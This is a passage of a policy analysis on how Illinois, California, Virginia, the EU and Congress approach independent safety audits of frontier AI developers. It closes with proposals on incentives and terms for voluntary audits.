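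To forestall regulation, a company might support a modest federal law that replaced stricter state laws. It might also support one because it sells nationwide and would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. OpenAI could show which motive matters more by saying whether it would accept a federal law as strict as the strictest state law. Supporting the revised FRONTIER Act, which would leave stronger state laws in place, would be better evidence that it wants audits for their own sake.

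### What Illinois will require

The Illinois Senate passed the audit law by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Safe Superintelligence has no products to sell, so it would not have to be audited however powerful its models became.

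A company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets this definition, whichever is later. Like the White House accord, the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

The auditor will report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. The law lists what the framework must cover, such as danger thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use, but does not specify how strict it must be. A company can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

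The rules on access are better than the terms OpenAI and METR agreed in August. The auditor must get all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and notes. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

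Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may cut material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. The law doesn't provide anyone to settle disputes about the cuts. Even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency have a right only to the redacted report.

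The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. A company that skipped its first audit might be fined no more than an AAL-2 audit would have cost. For a company with billions in revenue, the embarrassment of breaking the law is probably a bigger deterrent than the fine.

### California's rules for auditors, and Virginia's study

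California regulates auditors but doesn't require any AI company to hire one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), already in force, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. In September 2026, the state added two laws about the auditors who might check those frameworks.

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The final text drops the original bill's liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version would also have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law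 relies instead on working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the companies will help choose the criteria for their own auditors.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans unregistered auditors starting 1 January 2029. Auditors may not audit systems they helped design, and they must disclose gaps in their access. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version stops them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company a week after it ends. The law covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary audit of other dangers may fall outside it.

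Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asked for a report by 1 November 2026 on whether the state could create a framework for verification organisations. The legislature set aside $25,000 for the study, according to its *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). If the study goes as intended, a licensing bill could follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

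### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Companies that sign that chapter promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is at least about as safe as one they have already assessed. They may also skip it if they search early, such as through a public call open for 20 working days, and find no qualified evaluator, but they must then account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. That exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, though a company could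 abuse it by advertising terms that no good evaluator would accept.

These evaluations fall short of full audits, but the penalties are much heavier than in Illinois. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, a hundred times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

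### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits twice a year and suspended state laws on AI development. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

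The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It proposed national standards for independent audits, with duties that varied by developer size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would rush through a bill of their own after the November elections.

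As of early December, the three main proposals are a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from the three-year freeze proposed in June. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

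Illinois will let companies follow a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent independent audits. A federal law that relied on government evaluators alone would probably not qualify, so companies might still need the Illinois audit.

### How long audits remain voluntary

| Place | What outsiders must examine | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Large developers' compliance with the law, every year | Companies must hire auditors from 1 January 2028 |
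| California | Nothing, but auditors of compliance with state law must register | Registration from 1 January 2029 |
| New York | Nothing | None |
| Virginia | Nothing | None |
| European Union | Models from companies that signed the code's safety chapter, with exceptions | Already applies |
| United States, federal law | Nothing | None |

Large American developers therefore have almost 13 months before any law requires them to hire an auditor. An AAL-2 audit takes several months and the company then has 30 days to publish, so a company that hires its auditor in January 2028 might publish the first report that summer. Audits will remain voluntary for the foreseeable future for frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The accord's deadline of 31 December 2026 comes much sooner, but it is not legally binding.

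### New York City's law on hiring software

An audit law can take effect without producing many audits. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, which the law also requires.

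The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer needs an audit only if its software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. An employer that expects a bad result also has a good reason to decide it is exempt, because a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue.

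The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

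Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its thresholds for revenue and computing power leave less room for argument, though outsiders will often have to estimate the computing power. From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have. In 2028, a journalist could check that list against the audits on the companies' websites in an afternoon. But only the attorney general can sue a company whose audit is missing.

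### What a law could give companies that go first

A company that gets an audit in 2027 will receive no credit for it under the Illinois law. Lawmakers could change this by letting a recent voluntary audit count as the first compulsory one, provided it met the same rules on independence, access and publication. SB 813 already directs California's agency to accept existing audit reports where practicable, if they meet its requirements.

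Lawmakers could also reduce fines for faults that a company finds and repairs. The US Environmental Protection Agency has done this since the 1990s. A company that discovers a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and it excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. A similar policy would make a bad finding less expensive for Tarnbrook and, unlike a complete liability shield, would still let victims sue.

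### What to ask of companies that volunteer

Someone negotiating a voluntary audit can make it harder for the company to use the audit to argue against a future law. The company should state publicly that it supports a legal requirement at least as strict as the terms it has accepted. If it refuses, it probably wants to be able to stop the audits. The company should also promise not to lobby for any federal law that would cancel state audit requirements before a federal replacement is working. Finally, it should disclose what it and the trade associations it funds tell lawmakers about audits.

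The audit should also be useful to lawmakers. The company could publish the contract, except for the fee and security details, and let the auditor tell legislators which records it could not get and which methods failed. Lawmakers could then base a law on more than the company's own account of what went well. For a large developer, the contract should last until the auditor has finished the first audit under the Illinois law, so that the company cannot stop in 2027 and leave a gap between audits.

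Campaigners should not offer to drop a bill in return for voluntary audits. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, companies volunteer because they expect a law if they don't, and they have much less reason to continue once that threat is gone.
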